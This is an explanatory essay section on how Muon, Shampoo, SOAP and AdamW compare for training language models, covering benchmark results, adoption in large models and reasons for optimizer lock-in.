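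Shampoo, from 2018, takes a more elaborate approach. It keeps running averages of $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$, which record how the gradients of different rows and columns vary together. Calling these averages $L$ and $R$, the update is proportional to

$$L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4}$$

Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a study from Nvidia, that Shampoo's update would be exactly Muon's if its averages contained only the current gradient. Shampoo's averages also include earlier gradients, but their inverse roots take a lot of computation. SOAP, a method derived from Shampoo, uses the same averages to rotate the gradient into better coordinates, applies Adam there and rotates the result back.

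Muon needs no inverse roots. It keeps a running average of the gradient, scales it down, and puts it through about five rounds of a polynomial that changes each singular value $x$ to

$$3.4445x-4.7750x^3+2.0315x^5$$

After five rounds, a singular value of 1 becomes about 0.70 and one of 0.1 becomes about 0.71, so the tenfold difference almost disappears. Each round takes three matrix multiplications, which GPUs perform very efficiently.

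| Optimizer | Stored numbers per weight (square matrix) | Main extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2 | Almost none |
| Muon | 1 | About 15 matrix multiplications |
| Shampoo | 4, or 5 with momentum | Inverse roots of two matrices |
| SOAP | 6 | Rotations and matrix decompositions |

Muon uses less memory than AdamW, but it is harder to run on many GPUs. Large training systems usually save memory by giving each GPU an equal slice of the weights and of the optimizer's averages. AdamW can update any slice on its own, whereas Muon, Shampoo and SOAP need whole matrices. Nvidia had to write a new distributed optimizer that assigns complete layers to GPUs, and extra code to handle matrices too large for one GPU.

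Muon slows training less when the batch is larger. Five rounds on a $d\times d$ matrix take about $30d^3$ arithmetic operations, while training that matrix on $B$ tokens takes about $6d^2B$, so Muon increases the arithmetic by a fraction of roughly $5d/B$. The increase is 47% for $d=384$ and a batch of 4,096 tokens, but less than 0.1% for $d=4{,}096$ and 25 million tokens.

Measurements also show that Muon slowed training much more on small models than on a very large one. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 18 and 34 million parameters at the smaller batch size, using Muon's reference code. Muon reached a lower loss on the same data, but its optimizer steps took more than half of the training time, and AdamW did better when both were given the same amount of time. In a large-scale test on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 model,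 which NVIDIA described in April 2026, useful throughput was only 2% lower with Muon than with AdamW.

### What the controlled comparisons found

For years it was hard to tell whether any alternative was better than Adam. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) attributes stalled progress to the lack of a convincing way to compare optimizers, and introduces a benchmark called AlgoPerf. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first AlgoPerf competition, which measured how long each optimizer took to reach a target score on eight tasks, including image classification, speech recognition and translation. All entries ran on the same hardware, so Shampoo's extra computation counted against it.

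The main contest also limited tuning. Entrants had to specify one set of possible settings for all eight tasks. The organizers tried five of these settings on each task and kept the fastest result. They repeated this with five random seeds and took the median. An optimizer that needed 50 attempts to work well would have done badly.

| Entry | Score | Average time saved against baseline |
|---|---|---|
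| Distributed Shampoo | 0.78 | 28% |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 0.71 | 27% |
| Generalized Adam | 0.64 | 11% |
| NadamW (baseline) | 0.57 | – |

A score of 1 would mean that an entry was the fastest on every task. Shampoo was the fastest on only two, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the best entry, but it was more consistent than its rivals. Its 28% reduction in training time made it about 1.4 times as fast as the baseline, a version of AdamW with a different form of momentum. But most of that improvement was available without Shampoo's matrices, because Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no learning-rate schedule, was only about 2% slower than Shampoo on average.

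According to *Purifying Shampoo* (2025), even the winning entry took its step sizes from Adam, a technique called grafting. The competition also had no language-model pretraining task, so its results don't show how Shampoo would compare there.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. For models of up to about 500 million parameters, they tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time until no further change helped. They then used the results to predict good settings for a 1.2-billion-parameter model. To measure speed, they estimated how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss as each alternative.

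| Model size | Best speedup over tuned AdamW |
|---|---|
| 130 million | About 1.4× |
| 300 and 520 million | About 1.3× |
| 1.2 billion | About 1.1× |

The fastest optimizers were all matrix-based, like Muon and SOAP. But at 1.2 billion parameters, their lower loss no longer led to better benchmark results, with Muon averaging 66.98 and AdamW 67.15. The speedups are measured in tokens and exclude the optimizer's own running time, which Wen and colleagues put at less than 10% extra for a good implementation. An overhead close to 10% would cancel the whole speedup at the largest size.

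Wen and colleagues attribute many of the 2× speedups claimed in earlier papers to poorly tuned baselines, the same problem that affected comparisons of DPO and PPO. Several of those papers used a learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe, and changing that one setting made AdamW about twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Some researchers who stayed with AdamW may have had good reason to doubt the alternatives.

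### Muon's spread to large models

Muon came out of an informal contest to train a small version of GPT as quickly as possible. According to the Simons Foundation, the record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.23 minutes by August 2026. Such short runs let Keller Jordan and others test many ideas, which helped produce a challenger to the standard method.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, was the first very large model to use Muon. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports training on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss, using Muon with QK-clip, a technique added for stability. Moonshot's researchers had earlier reported that Muon needed only about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. Wen and colleagues criticize that study for comparing models partway through training and using the same settings for both optimizers.

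Wen and colleagues' trend implied that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But Khona and colleagues found that Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW in two much larger models, one with 30 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens and another with 72 billion trained on 1 trillion. Benchmark results were less consistent. On the smaller model, where both optimizers used the same batch size, Muon led by about 3 points in math and tied in coding. On the larger one, where Muon used twice AdamW's batch size, it led by 4.5 points in coding but trailed by about 3 in math.

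The two studies differ in batch size as well as model size. Khona and colleagues used at least 25 million tokens per update, about 50 times as many as one of the tuned AdamW runs in the earlier study. When batches become very large, AdamW makes less progress per token, and Muon loses less efficiency. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Shah, Polloreno and colleagues, 2025) reports the same advantage. Larger batches let a developer use more GPUs at once and finish sooner, so an optimizer that works well with them can be valuable to a large company even if it helps a university laboratory little. However, Khona and colleagues used a formula to transfer learning rates between optimizers instead of tuning each one separately, which may have favored either optimizer.

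Hernanz (2026) reports in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* that by October 2026, most leading open mixture-of-experts models used Muon for their weight matrices. In such models, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. Those using Muon include DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Kimi. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 switched to a variant of Muon partway through training.

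AdamW is still in use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes keeping it for several parts of the model, including the layers that read and predict tokens. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with AdamW even though it was developing software for Muon and testing it at scale. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) says the team reused its previous model's recipe with a few adjustments. This is consistent with an established recipe being valuable, but the report doesn't give a reason for keeping AdamW.

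### Increasing returns and the hardware lottery

The economist W. Brian Arthur described in 1989 how a technology can win because people have already adopted it. Suppose an easy method is worth $10+0.1n$ to a new user after $n$ people have adopted it, and a hard method is worth $4+0.3n$. The first user compares 10 with 4 and chooses the easy method. That makes it more attractive to the second user, who also chooses it, as does everyone after that. Each user makes the best choice available, but after 100 adoptions the easy method is worth 20, while the hard one would have been worth 34 if those people had adopted it instead.

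In Arthur's main model, users have different preferences and arrive in random order. If many early users happen to prefer the same technology, it can get so far ahead that even people who would otherwise prefer its rival choose it, and the market is locked in from then on.

Adam benefits from increasing returns. In *Survey of Optimizers*, Xu (2026) calls AdamW a "mature engineering contract", with predictable behavior, routine distributed code and years of tested recipes, and argues that a replacement's benefits must outweigh the total risk of switching. DPO gained from shared tools and tutorials in the same way. Existing models also make it harder to leave Adam, because fine-tuning an Adam-trained model with Muon can make it forget more relative to what it learns if the learning rate is badly chosen.

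But Adam's lock-in was weak enough for Muon to break within about two years. A laboratory can switch optimizers without waiting for its competitors to do the same. Developers also made switching easier. DeepSeek, for example, rescaled Muon's updates so that it could reuse its AdamW settings. The savings grow with the size of a training run, but much of the engineering work does not, so the largest developers have the most reason to switch. Smaller teams have less to gain and can tolerate fewer mistakes. Akhtar and colleagues found that, with Muon, picking one of their candidate settings at random gave an expected result 13.7% worse than the best, compared with 7.5% worse with AdamW.

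Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* offers a related explanation, that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Suitable hardware for neural networks, for example, took decades to arrive. Adam suits systems that divide weights into arbitrary slices, and Muon suits GPUs because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications. Shampoo and SOAP fit less well. In one of Khona and colleagues' tests, an improved SOAP had a slightly lower loss than Muon for most of the run, and Wen and colleagues found that SOAP overtook Muon when small models trained on a lot of data. Most developers that left AdamW still chose Muon, the easier of the two.

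### Whether models were built to suit Adam

Architecture choices could also contribute to lock-in. If researchers test every new architecture with Adam, they will discard changes that help only with another optimizer. After ten years, Adam may look strong partly because the architectures researchers kept suit it.

There are some signs of this. Muon tended to make attention scores grow too large in Moonshot's models, so Kimi K2 needed QK-clip. DeepSeek-V4 didn't need it because its attention design normalizes the inputs to those scores. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a model without extra gating between layers had typical gradients roughly twice as large as versions with it, and the gating also lowered the loss. But all the models in that comparison were trained with Muon, so the gating might have helped AdamW just as much.

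Hernanz found that Muon made it harder to spread tokens evenly among the experts in the first mixture-of-experts layer. Halving Muon's learning rate removed most of the effect in the smaller of two test models and slightly improved the loss. A poorly chosen learning rate can therefore look like a mismatch between architecture and optimizer.

Default settings seem to favor AdamW in some comparisons. AdamW's usual weight decay is 0.1, but Wen and colleagues found that Kron, a matrix-based optimizer, needed about 0.5 to beat it. But the widely used GPT-3 learning rate was far from ideal for AdamW. To test whether architectures developed with Adam also favor it, researchers would have to develop architectures separately with Adam and Muon, then train each with both optimizers.

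### Why the comparison with DPO is limited

Optimizers mostly differ in how much compute they need to reach a given loss. If Muon is 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, someone who stays with AdamW can train on 10% more tokens and get about the same loss. The criticism that DPO has a lower performance ceiling is more serious, because extra training can't make up for that.

The optimizer studies would also have trouble detecting a difference in performance ceilings. AlgoPerf times each run only until it reaches its target, and Wen and colleagues calculate speedups by assuming that AdamW can match any other optimizer's loss with enough extra data. A developer that has run out of good text, or can't wait for a longer run, may not be able to match that loss with AdamW.

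Pretraining loss alone may also be a poor measure of an optimizer. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compared the two optimizers on 60-million-parameter models pretrained on between 2.4 and 38.4 billion tokens. Muon always had the lower pretraining loss. After fine-tuning on math questions, however, the AdamW models with enough pretraining data better balanced learning the new material with remembering the old. The study tested only tiny models.
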